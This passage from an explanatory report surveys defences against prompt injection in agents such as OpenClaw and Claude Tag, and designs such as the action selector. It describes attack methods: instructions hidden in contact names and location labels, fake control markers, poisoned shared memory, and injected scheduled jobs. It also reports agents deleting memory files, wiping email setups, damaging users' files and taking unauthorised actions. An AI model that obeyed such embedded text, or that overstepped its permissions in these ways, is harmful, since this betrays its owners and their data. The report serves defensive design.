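Direct messages use pairing by default, which means the owner approves each new sender. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing* page, pairing codes expire after an hour, and approval does not let the sender use the agent in groups. For stricter control, the owner can use an allowlist, which is a fixed list of permitted senders, or turn off direct messages. Opening them to everyone requires an explicit setting.

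Permission to talk to the agent is separate from the power to administer it. The "command owner" holds that power and can change the configuration and approve shell commands. If no command owner exists yet, approving the first sender from the command line automatically gives that person the role, whereas the graphical control panel offers it as a separate choice. A new user who tests pairing from the command line with a friend's account could therefore make the friend command owner by accident.

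Groups need their own list of senders. If the researcher posing as Chris reached Ash through a direct message, pairing would have stopped the attack, because nobody had approved the researcher's account. If the private channel was on the shared server, stopping the attack would have required a group allowlist containing only the real Chris's user ID. Either check would have worked whatever name the researcher used.

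Allowlists also make up for a weakness of separate sessions. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, so what one person tells the agent may come up in its conversation with another. It recommends a separate session for each sender if several people can write to the agent. This protects privacy, but the agent also loses its suspicions about a person when a new session starts, as it did when the false owner moved to a new channel. An allowlist still applies then because the gateway checks it in every session.

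OpenClaw's May 2026 guide includes a cautious starting configuration that lets the agent use messaging tools but denies it the shell, the file system and automation. The guide also advises owners not to give an agent that handles untrusted text any tools that change its configuration or schedule jobs, since the effects of those tools can outlast the conversation. With these restrictions, Ash could not have deleted its memory files or wiped its email setup.

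Restricting tools would have protected Jarvis less, because its job was to manage a mailbox. An assistant that can read email and reply to messages can reveal an email's contents in a reply, and it needs both abilities to do its job. The owner has to restrict who can make requests, or have the software check who may see each email.

The May guide calls system prompt instructions such as "never reveal private data" "soft guidance only". OpenClaw enforces limits through allowlists, tool restrictions, command approval and sandboxing. But by default, it let an agent with a single trusted owner run shell commands on the owner's machine without approval. This is convenient, and it would be fairly safe if the agent read only text that the owner had written.

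### Other people's text in the owner's messages

Owners often pass on text from other people when they forward messages, share contacts or ask about places someone has sent them. An allowlist checks only the account that delivered the message, so it lets this text through as if the owner had written it.

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, describes tests of an OpenClaw agent that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model did not follow an instruction hidden in an image. The researchers then hid a similar instruction in the name of a shared contact, in an electronic business card and in the label of a shared location. In all three cases, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless test script from the researchers' server.

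An attacker would have to get the victim to share the item with the agent, for example by suggesting that they look up the contact's business online. The victim could not see the instruction. The agent received it in a message from its authorised owner, so neither pairing nor an allowlist would have stopped the instruction.

OpenClaw already put markers around web pages to show the model they came from an untrusted source. It did not do this for contact names and location labels, which it inserted directly into the owner's message. Imperva suspects that the image attack failed because models have been trained to resist hidden text in images, while a contact name is an unusual place for an instruction. Imperva's report gives no success rates, so its explanation is a plausible guess about a few successful demonstrations.

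Imperva reported its findings to the OpenClaw team before publishing them. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw moved contact names, business-card fields and location labels out of the message into a separate structured part of the context that it marks as untrusted. This should help considerably. When Siu and colleagues labelled documents with their source, models refused 91% of the requests in documents by unverified authors. But the text still reaches the model, which can ignore the label. Imperva found similar weaknesses in other assistants, and notes that there is no standard for turning contacts, locations and similar objects into text for a model.

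The same mistake occurred elsewhere in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four advisories in which the software passed outside text to the model as if it were only information. In one, details attached to a Slack channel ended up in the system prompt, which holds the developer's own instructions. Such text would have been harmless in an ordinary program that only displayed it.

According to OpenClaw, an owner can also filter quoted messages and thread history so that only text from permitted senders reaches the model. This helps in groups, where the software can tell who wrote an earlier message. It can't help when the owner pastes a stranger's text into a new message, because the platform then records the owner as the author.

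In February, MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues methods of attack, reviewed four OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations from the preceding weeks. An allowlist of chat senders probably wouldn't have stopped any of them. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, with stored passwords for other services. Another used a malicious skill, an add-on that owners download to give their agent new abilities. In a third, an attacker could take over the machine after a single click on a link.

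In the remaining demonstration, the security company HiddenLayer used a web page whose text imitated the markers that control the model. The agent ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts and let the attacker send it further commands from a server. Fake authority markers can therefore succeed in other circumstances, although the Discord agent rejected them more than 14 times. OpenClaw now removes many imitation markers from outside text before it reaches the model. It does this mainly to protect owners who run their own models, because some of the software for doing so can mistake typed markers for real ones.

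MITRE recommends restricting the tools an agent can use on untrusted data, because web pages, messages and skills can carry instructions. To do this, the software would need to track where each piece of text came from. But MITRE found that OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, owners' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each. A stranger's instruction saved in memory could therefore later look like one of the agent's own notes.

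## Claude Tag in Slack

OpenClaw leaves most restrictions to its owner. Claude Tag can do almost as many kinds of work, but Anthropic runs it on its own computers and has built several limits into the surrounding software. It launched in Slack as a beta for business customers on 23 June 2026, according to the reference note *Claude Tag*. Someone types @Claude in a channel with a request, and Claude might answer a question, chart last week's signups or fix a bug. *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, by derivai, reports that Claude has full control of a virtual machine that exists only for that session. It can write and run any code there, and the main limits apply when its work reaches other systems.

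### Access that follows the channel

In a channel, Claude uses its own accounts, not those of the person asking. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, an administrator gives Claude an account in each service, such as the company's data warehouse, and chooses the channels where Claude may use it. Everyone in such a channel gets the same access. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will summarise a document for someone who doesn't have permission to open it, as long as Claude's account does.

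This mismatch between the agent's permissions and the employee's was a fault in Beede's tests of company assistants, but it is deliberate in Claude Tag. Anthropic argues that it makes Claude predictable, because what Claude can do never depends on who asked. It also means that people can get access by joining a channel. In most workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private ones. A company can also attach access to every channel whose name matches a pattern, and then anyone who can rename a channel can give it that access. OpenClaw's allowlists had a similar weakness when they relied on names that users could change.

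In July 2026, Pluto Security, which sells security software for workplaces that use AI, tested whether people in its own live Slack workspace could use Claude Tag to read a private channel they didn't belong to. Claude read the channel only when the request came from inside it. It told a non-member that it could not find the channel, and it refused even a member who asked from somewhere else. This protects Slack conversations, but anyone in a channel can still use the outside services connected to that channel.

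The testers also sent Claude a direct message, and it refused to work until they connected a personal account. This may have changed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a direct message from someone without a connected account "reaches bundles", which are named sets of access that an administrator puts together.

The biggest change since July came on 24 September, when Claude began to use people's own connectors in channels. Connectors are tools linked to a person's Claude account, such as a calendar or email. Claude asks for approval in a prompt that only the requester can see, then works with that person's permissions. This is close to the remedy for the fault Beede found, but it also brings private data into shared threads. In June, according to *Claude Tag*, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never give indirect access to private documents, because it involved no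 personal credentials.

Anthropic says other people's messages cannot use the requester's connectors, and Claude treats those messages as information about the task. The first protection appears to be an access rule, but the second depends on the model, so injected text might still influence what Claude does with data the requester is allowed to see, as it did in the Slack AI case. The requester can review every result before Claude posts it. Without that review, an automatic check holds back results that look sensitive. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee". Enterprise administrators can make the review compulsory, but they have no setting to turn the feature off.

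### Keys outside the sandbox

Each thread has its own sandbox. When code in the sandbox calls an outside service, the request passes through Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against rules an administrator has set. If the destination belongs to a connected service, the proxy takes the credential from a separate store, adds it to the request and forwards it. The model and the sandbox do not receive the credential.

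Claude can still use the key. If an injected instruction got past the model, Claude could query the data warehouse with its account's full permissions. Administrators can limit a credential to certain kinds of request, such as reading but not deleting. This restricts which functions Claude can call, but not which records they return. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the account itself to the folders or projects Claude needs.

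The proxy blocks every destination unless a rule allows it. A request goes through if it matches a connected service, if an administrator has listed the site, or if the sandbox's general network setting permits it. Any one of these is enough, so a broad general setting makes a careful list of sites pointless. The default setting, which Anthropic now calls "Limited access", allows common sources of software packages and some developer sites, so a new installation is mostly closed. Anthropic says administrators can choose a stricter level, such as "None".

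Pluto Security asked Claude to contact a server that no rule allowed. The proxy refused the connection, and Anthropic's log recorded the refusal along with the user, channel and thread. The testers then asked Claude to read and summarise an ordinary page on a server they controlled, to check whether its tool for reading web pages took a different route. The proxy blocked this too, before any of the page loaded. Web search does take a different route, because it runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude can use what a search returns, but it can't open a result from the sandbox unless a rule allows that site.

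By default, Claude can only make read requests to a site that an administrator has listed. This stops most uploads, but a read request can still carry data in its address, as the link from Slack AI did. The protection therefore depends on which sites are on the list and who can see their logs.

Agent Proxy has no control over link previews, which Slack's own servers fetch, so companies still need to switch those off.

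### Limits on GitHub

Claude usually submits code changes as pull requests, which people can review before merging them into the main version. Companies use GitHub Actions to run automated jobs called workflows, often with access to secrets such as passwords for other systems. In July, Claude could not directly start a new workflow, delete a workflow's records, or turn a workflow on or off, and no administrator could lift this restriction. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explained that starting a workflow runs new code with the repository's secrets, "so it needs a person". Pluto Security listed the block among the controls Anthropic had built well.

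The block still left Claude some ways to affect workflows. Claude could already edit the files that define them and propose the changes in a pull request. It could also trigger some workflows indirectly, because they run whenever anyone uploads new code.

Anthropic has since removed much of the block. According to its current documentation, Claude can start, enable, and disable workflows designed for manual use, and delete their logs. It still can't approve a workflow that is waiting for a person, or send one type of event that starts workflows. Injected text can't override a limit like this, but the vendor can change it. A company that relied on the July version has lost part of its protection without changing its own settings, and Claude's ability to delete logs could make an incident harder to investigate.

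Claude can also propose changes to its own skills, which are written instructions for using a tool or following a procedure. A changed skill affects every channel that uses it. In July, Anthropic's *Set up a skills repository Claude can update* stated that each change reached channels only after a human approved the merge. In the current version, Claude still opens the pull request and a person merges it. But Anthropic now refers administrators who want to require human approval to GitHub's review settings, so the safeguard seems to depend on how each company has configured its repository.

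The person who approves the change may be the one who asked for it. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but Claude is the author of these, so if the repository requires one approval, the requester can approve and merge the change alone. In July, pull requests requested by direct message were in the requester's name, so GitHub's rule applied to the requester, but Claude is now the author of those too. Anthropic suggests requiring two approvals for all changes, or adding an automatic check that requires two only for Claude's.

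### Instructions and refusals

Administrators can also give Claude custom instructions for a channel, such as where to file tickets. Anthropic describes these as "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and advises using access controls to block actions. By default, anyone in the channel who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit the instructions. A colleague could therefore remove a rule against touching billing records, for example, and the model might not follow the rule even if it stayed in place.

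Anthropic writes in an engineering post that instructions, training and filters "shape only what the agent tends to do", whereas a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it.

Pluto Security tested how Claude tends to respond to injected text. The testers put harmless test instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and a repository's documentation. Some instructions were blunt, and others posed as a colleague's request or a team convention. A person then asked Claude for something ordinary, such as a summary of a GitHub issue. Claude did what the person asked, refused the embedded instruction and pointed it out. It also refused when the testers had added a channel instruction saying such requests were already authorised.

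Another test used the repository's bug report template instead of an obvious injected command. The template included a request for details of the machine's configuration, which could expose secrets. When the testers asked Claude to run some tests and report the failure, it filed an accurate report on GitHub without those details and warned that the template looked like an attempt to extract data.

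The most demanding test was probably the one that used CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude loads automatically after copying a repository. The software presents this file as trusted configuration, unlike a message or an issue. Claude refused rules in the file that would have made it post to a channel or add a tracking tag, but it followed a harmless formatting rule, so anyone who can change the file can influence how Claude behaves.

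Labels may account for some of this resistance. When Claude reads a channel's history, the software marks the messages as untrusted and adds an instruction to treat them as data. Similar labels helped in Siu and colleagues' tests, though not every time.

Claude refused every injection that Pluto Security tried, but the testers do not conclude that it is immune. They tried only a small set of instructions, and the model can respond differently to the same text another time. If an attack works 5% of the time, thirty attempts in a row would still all fail about one time in five. An adaptive attacker would also learn from each refusal, as the researcher who kept rewording the Discord "constitution" did. Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, so the results may not hold for other models.

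Pluto Security's report ends with an advertisement for its products. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks that customers must manage themselves, but little reason to exaggerate how well Claude resisted. This makes the refusals it reports more credible, though they come from one small set of tests.

In one case, Claude recognised a disguised attempt to send data to the testers' server and refused. The proxy that limits network access would have blocked the connection even if Claude had complied.

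### Memory that anyone can write to

The network limit does not stop Claude from telling a colleague something false. Claude keeps notes between conversations, and in July it shared notes from public channels across the whole workspace. Pluto Security had one user save a harmless fact in a public channel. Claude repeated it word for word to a different user in another channel, with a link to the original message. It later volunteered the fact when answering a general question, and mentioned that other people had recently asked about it.

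An attacker could use this to spread a plausible falsehood, such as the wrong contact for urgent payments. Claude would present it as the company's own knowledge. The link to the original message would help a careful reader, but many people would probably not follow it.

Notes from private channels did not appear in public ones. Claude refused to save a value that the testers described as an access code, because colleagues could see it, but agreed to save the same value once they described it as harmless.

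Anthropic has since divided the memory. According to its current documentation, each channel has its own notes, and separate workspace notes hold facts that apply more widely. A note kept for one public channel should no longer turn up in another, which reduces accidental leaks. But Claude can still add workspace notes from any public channel, and it reads them everywhere, including private channels. Anyone in a channel can save or correct memory by talking to Claude.

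This weakens the advice to keep powerful credentials in private channels. Keeping them there limits who can ask Claude to use them, but text from a public channel can still be in Claude's context when Claude uses them. Owners, who have the top administrative role, can inspect and delete the notes. A stricter design would let anyone suggest a workspace note but require an administrator to approve it.

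Claude can also carry text between channels by posting it. According to Anthropic, it can post in other public channels it has joined, and a line under each message shows which channel it came from and who last addressed Claude there. When Beede's testers got an assistant to send a phishing message to all staff, a line like this might have made readers suspicious. But it could also identify someone who had only asked for a summary of a thread containing injected text.

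### Jobs without approval

Claude can also work on a schedule. Pluto Security found that a channel member could create a daily job with one sentence and no confirmation step. Anthropic calls such a job a routine, and it has the same access as any other request in the channel. It keeps running if its creator leaves the company, but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. Any channel member can also change it or turn it off.

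Testers hid a request for a daily job in a support ticket and asked Claude for a summary of the ticket. Claude refused to create the job and told them to ask for it directly if they wanted it. The refusal came from the model, and the software had no check requiring a person to confirm the job.

According to Anthropic's current glossary, anyone in a channel can still set up a routine. Personal connectors don't work in routines, so a routine can't keep reading an employee's email after the employee has forgotten about it. Anthropic says that when a channel member asks Claude to add a plugin (a package of skills), which is also a lasting change, someone in the channel must first press a Confirm button. Requiring the same confirmation for routines would stop injected text from creating one unnoticed, although a malicious member could still press the button.

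Claude's unprompted replies create another opening for prompt injection. Claude now looks at all the messages in a channel to decide when to join in, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*. An attacker's message could therefore reach the model without anyone asking Claude to read it.

### Actions missing from the log

After an incident, investigators need to know what Claude did and who asked for it. In July, Anthropic offered an hourly record of Claude's network traffic, but it left out GitHub and anything sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Pluto Security had Claude create an issue on GitHub and found no trace of it in the record, although the record included details of a blocked visit to a test server.

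The testers also reported that the list of scheduled jobs did not show who created each job. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated in the same month that the creator's name appeared in a separate window with the job's details. The testers may have missed that window, or their version may have lacked it.

Anthropic now calls the network record "best effort" and warns that a missing entry does not prove that Claude made no request. There is still no single log of every task and who requested it. Enterprise customers can now retrieve full transcripts that include tool calls and their results, which should supply much of the missing information. Other customers have to check the logs of each connected service. These logs usually identify only Claude's account, not the person who requested the task, though Claude's pull requests on GitHub link to the Slack thread where the work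 began.

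## The action-selector pattern and what it guarantees

Even with its limits, Claude Tag can do too many things for anyone to list in advance. A developer who wants such a list needs a much narrower design, such as the action selector, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described in June 2025.

The action-selector pattern is one of six designs in their paper, all for agents that do a particular job. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which useful agents can.

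### A switch statement with a model inside

In the action-selector pattern, a language model reads a request in ordinary language and chooses one or more actions from a list that the developer has written. The model's choice works like the value in a switch statement, which determines which prepared block of code runs. The software runs the chosen actions and sends the result to the user without showing it to the model. The developer can also let the model fill in part of an action, such as the order number in a database query.

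Withholding tool results from the agent closes a common route for injected text. An action selector can look up an order without reading the record, whereas an ordinary agent reads whatever the record contains, perhaps including a delivery note written by a stranger, before deciding what to do next.

All six designs follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define a consequential action as one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The principle also covers the agent's replies, which should not, for example, leak data through a link or manipulate another agent that reads them later.

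If only the owner can message an action selector, and the owner types every request, no untrusted text reaches the model. In a chat channel, the request may come from a stranger, so protection depends on the list of actions containing nothing a stranger could use to do harm.

### The worst item on the list

The paper's example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the settings panel for changing a password, or refer them to the panel for changing payment details.

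Suppose an attacker has complete control over which action the model picks, perhaps because a customer has pasted the attacker's text into the chat. The customer asks about a late delivery, and the bot sends them to the password panel. This is annoying, but the bot has no action that can change the password. The other two actions would do no more harm.

A short formula captures the reasoning. Let *A* be the list of actions, and let *H*(*a*) be the greatest harm that action *a* can do in any situation where the software would run it. Whatever message *m* arrives, the model picks some action *a*(*m*) from the list, so

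*H*(*a*(*m*)) ≤ max *H*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *A*.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the message or the model. A cleverer attack or a weaker model can make the worst action more likely, but not more harmful. A developer can therefore work out the limit before the bot goes live, whereas an attack success rate describes only the attacks and models tested. David C's test, which is to consider what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools, gives the same answer for this design.

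Limiting an agent to a fixed set of actions is useful only if the worst action in the set is tolerable. Freysa, an agent in a 2024 game, could only approve or refuse a payout, and every attacker wanted it to approve.

Whether the same three actions are harmless also depends on where the bot works. On the shop's website, the link to the last order goes to the customer. In a Discord channel, everyone present sees the link, and they can also see the order if the link opens without a login. If the bot identifies customers by display name, an impostor can ask for someone else's order.

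### A refund with a free amount

Suppose the shop adds a refund to the list and lets the model fill in the amount. An attacker still can't make the bot delete an order or email the customer list, because neither action is available. But the list no longer limits how much the attacker can take, because the attacker's message can influence the amount. The worst outcome is now the largest refund the payment system will accept. In the formula, the maximum has to cover every action together with every value the model may give it. If the model also fills in the account to pay, the attacker can choose who receives the money.

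Checking the format of the amount would not solve this, since 5,000 is as valid a number as 5. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to extract only specific structured fields from outside text, such as a choice from a fixed set. It adds that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it. A format check can keep instructions out of the amount field, but it can't confirm that the customer is owed the money.

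The shop can restore the limit by having ordinary code determine the amount. The code looks up what the customer paid, checks whether the order qualifies for a refund, and returns the money to the original card. The model then decides only whether to start this procedure.

Some refunds, such as compensation for a late delivery, need discretion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Customers sometimes mislead or threaten the worker, so the company's deterministic systems limit how much any customer can get.

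A ceiling on each refund doesn't limit the total unless the number of refunds is also limited. If the ceiling is *c*, the software allows *n* refunds per order, and a customer has *k* orders, the most that customer can get is *c* × *n* × *k*. With a ceiling of £20 and one refund per order, a customer with ten orders can get at most £200. If *n* has no limit, the ceiling only determines how many messages an attacker has to send to get a given amount.

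### What the guarantee requires

Every action must be safe to expose to everyone who can trigger it. The paper also considers a furniture shop whose bot can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Cancelling an order is safe only when the customer who placed it asks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the software ask for the customer's credentials before such an action, or prevent the bot from reaching any other customer's data during the session. Neither measure protects a customer who pastes in text that makes the bot cancel their own order. The shop could address that by letting customers undo a cancellation within an hour.

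Arguments need the same care as actions. Values that decide whose data or money is involved, such as a customer number or a recipient, should come from the login session or the company's records. For other arguments, the model can often choose from a short list of values. Free text is harder to make safe because a person or another model will read it. For example, an attacker who can write the title of a support ticket can mislead the employee who opens it or an agent that sorts tickets.

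The model must not read the results later, either. This takes care in a chat channel, because the bot's replies become part of the conversation. If the software loads the last 50 messages before each decision, the model will see its own earlier replies, including any results they quoted, such as a product review or delivery note.

Finally, the software has to limit repetition. Opening one unnecessary ticket does little harm, but opening ten thousand could bury the real ones. In the Discord experiment, about ten emails with large attachments were enough to disrupt a mail server. A limit for each account helps, but attackers may be able to create more accounts. A limit on the total works however many accounts they create, but then one attacker can use it up and leave genuine customers without service.

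### How far "immune" goes

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the action selector makes agents "immune to prompt injections". They use the word again for an assistant that finds and organises files on a user's computer, where an attacker controls the names or contents of some files. "Immune" is fair in this case if the model only translates the user's request into fixed commands and never looks at a file, because nothing in the files can then influence it.

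It is too strong for a chat bot, because the attacker's text may be in the request itself. The paper's version for the furniture shop starts from a list of requests that an honest customer might make. The software converts the incoming message and each approved request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then measures how similar two embeddings *u* and *v* are by the cosine of the angle between them:

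cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

A value near 1 means the texts are similar, and the software accepts a message that is close enough to an approved request. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate embeddings, for instance by tricking a customer into using a malicious prompt. They answer that all the approved requests are "presumably" safe to execute.

That answer works if the software runs the approved request. A manipulated match can then only select the wrong item from the list, so the harm can't exceed what the worst item could do. But if the software uses the same list and similarity test only to filter messages, then passes the customer's own words to an agent with tools, the guarantee is lost. A message can resemble an approved request while also asking for something else. The paper considers a filter like this for a booking assistant and concludes that the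 assistant remains vulnerable as long as the message is relevant to booking.

The developer also has to judge the actions in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that commands that seem innocuous can be unsafe together, though they are describing a file assistant that reads data while carrying out a plan, not the action selector. Even if that assistant can only search for files and move them, injected text could get it to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Fixing in advance which files the assistant looks for and where it puts them would prevent this, because the injected text could no longer influence those arguments.

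Fixed actions can still interact if one changes what another does. Suppose a bot can move finished drafts into a project folder and can also share that folder with a client. Each action is routine, but together they may give the client drafts meant to stay inside the company. The developer therefore has to consider each action in every state that the others could create. Three actions allow 3⁵ = 243 different five-step sequences, while thirty allow 24.3 million, so there is good reason to keep the list short.

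### What untrusted text can change in the other designs

The paper's other designs let agents do more, but each leaves something for untrusted text to influence.

In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls and their order before it reads any outside data. The data cannot add a call or change the order, but it can alter the values passed from one call to the next. This can be a serious weakness in an email assistant. If the user asks for a reply to a message that the attacker wrote, injected text could cause the assistant to look up more private information and hide it in the reply. Checking the recipient would not catch this, because the attacker is the intended recipient.

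Plan-then-execute also offers no protection against text in the request, since the model reads the request before it makes the plan. If strangers can address the agent in a channel, they can decide the plan. In a related design, code-then-execute, the model writes the plan as a short program. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, adds tracking of untrusted data through that program.

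Map-reduce divides the reading among isolated models. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. The software gives each file to a separate model, which can only answer yes or no when asked whether the file contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false yes about itself, but it can't affect the answer for any other file. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the attacker could also get a yes by replacing the file with an actual invoice.

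Another model then writes and sends the email, and the protection could fail if that model reads the malicious text in the selected files. The paper therefore requires either that ordinary code carries out the remaining steps, or that the second model receives only answers in a form that can't contain an injection. The accounting department will still receive the malicious file, and it may have an agent that reads attachments.

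The researchers apply the same design to job applications, with a separate model scoring each CV. An applicant can inflate their own score but cannot change anyone else's. This improves on a system in which one CV could discredit the others, but a false top score may be all a dishonest applicant needs.

Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design uses two models. The privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs.

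Injected text can't reach the model that makes the plan, but it can determine the variable's value. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted document, and the privileged model can send an email to that address without seeing it. Whoever wrote the document could therefore choose the recipient. To prevent this, the software would need a separate check that the address belongs to someone who should receive the message.

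A strict format for the quarantined model's answer reduces the risk. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest turning untrusted documentation into a formal description that limits function names to, for example, 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe, because a creative attacker might fit something harmful into a name. A yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list leaves no room for such text, though the answer may still be false.

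Context minimization deals with attacks in the user's own message. The software uses the message to decide what to look up, then removes it before the model writes a reply. If a customer asks for a car quote and adds instructions to give a large discount, those instructions can affect the search, but the model no longer sees them when it writes the quote. Willison says he is slightly confused by this design, but he thinks it works if the data that comes back cannot include any text from the original message.

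A prompt can still manipulate the search. The paper describes a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by highlighting passages in the official leaflet. A user's prompt could make the bot leave out the contraindications, the reasons why someone should not take the drug. The answer could then be dangerous even though every highlighted sentence is genuine.

### The cost in usefulness

An action selector would remove most of the file assistant's value. One of the paper's sample requests is to find all tax-related PDF files and move them to one folder. A model that could read the files might recognise a tax document with an uninformative name, but an action selector does not read the files. The developer would have to write commands that find the right files some other way. An action selector also rejects reasonable requests that its developer did not foresee.

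In some tasks, the next step depends on the result of the last one. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives the example of posting a message to the largest Slack channel, which requires looking up the channels' members first. A developer could add an action in which ordinary code compares the member counts and posts the message, but they would have to anticipate that someone would want it.

Tool results may also contain instructions that the agent needs. *RAISED* (2026) mentions a service that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result could not complete the task.

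Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a more general objection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the software isolates the agent from everything in the email, the agent will ignore the approval even when it is genuine, but if the agent accepts the statement, an attacker can deceive it by making the same claim falsely. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests.

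The argument is persuasive when an agent has only the claim to go on, but ordinary code can sometimes look up the truth. If the company records approvals in its expenses system, the code can check there and ignore the email. The argument also doesn't affect the limit set by the worst action on the list, because an agent with only harmless actions doesn't have to tell true claims from false ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves consider separating data from instructions justified for simple uses. They are mainly concerned about future agents that deal with many people and sources, for which a short list of harmless actions would rarely be enough.

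Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the designs by reasoning through ten case studies, but don't measure how much usefulness each design loses. For a customer-service bot, the loss may be small if most people ask for the same few things. A shop could estimate this loss in advance by counting how many of a month's past conversations the proposed actions would have resolved.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's view

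The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has favoured this general approach since December 2025. In a post for the agency, David C recommends that designers focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious content away from the model. He refers readers to the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues for designs that suit different situations. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use for a language model.

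He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their attempts. These failures should be fairly easy to spot with an action selector, because any attempt to call an action outside the list stands out.

Strict limits can make an agent less useful. According to The Record, the person who wrote the privilege-dropping rule that David C relays acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

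The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. As Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports, the agency told organisations to decide first how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely solely on the safeguards in a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommended sandboxes, with network access denied by default where possible and allowlists for the connections an agent needs. According to DIGIT, the advice also mentions "deterministic provers" as a possible extra safeguard, presumably software that proves an action satisfies a rule before it runs. The agency says formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

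The NCSC's advice allows for agents with more freedom than an action selector, as long as people oversee the riskier activity and can stop it.

### Asking a person first

Many agents ask someone to approve an action before it runs, but people approve too many of these requests. This makes approval a less reliable safeguard when a risky action, such as a refund, is on the list of allowed actions.

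Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and that one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the original. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

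The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But figures from ordinary use suggest a similar habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of these are probably for safe commands. They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. People seem more willing to think about an occasional decision they can understand.

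Many approval prompts give users little basis for a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products ask only whether to allow an action, without context, so users are essentially guessing. Others show the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most people won't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make a command's effect clear.

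A clear description of the next action may not be enough for a person to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the filename looks ordinary. To see that the request breaks the rule, the person approving it would have to know how the agent made the file.

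The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. When the prompt also explained how the earlier steps led to the current request, the rate was 24.2%, but this further drop could be due to chance. The better-informed participants took about twice as long over each decision and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests.

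Even with the best prompt, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in practice, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while a real user may approve hundreds of harmless ones before an attack arrives.

An action selector avoids some of these problems. It does not read supplier notes, so the invoice attack would not work on it. Because it has few actions, the software can ask for confirmation on only one or two, and the developer can write a plain question for each. Before a refund, for example, an employee might see the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the shop's records, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description of the action. If any detail changes after the employee approves, the software should ask again.

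## Freysa and Bankrbot

Freysa paid out without asking a person first. The game opened on 22 November 2024, and anyone could pay to send the agent a message and try to persuade it to hand over its prize pool. Freysa could approve or reject a transfer to the sender, and its instructions told it never to approve one.

Freysa held real cryptocurrency, but researchers had already built a similar game around an imaginary bank. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), players wrote instructions to guard an account at the bank, then attacked one another's accounts by trying to make an OpenAI model answer "access granted".

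### A game with two outcomes

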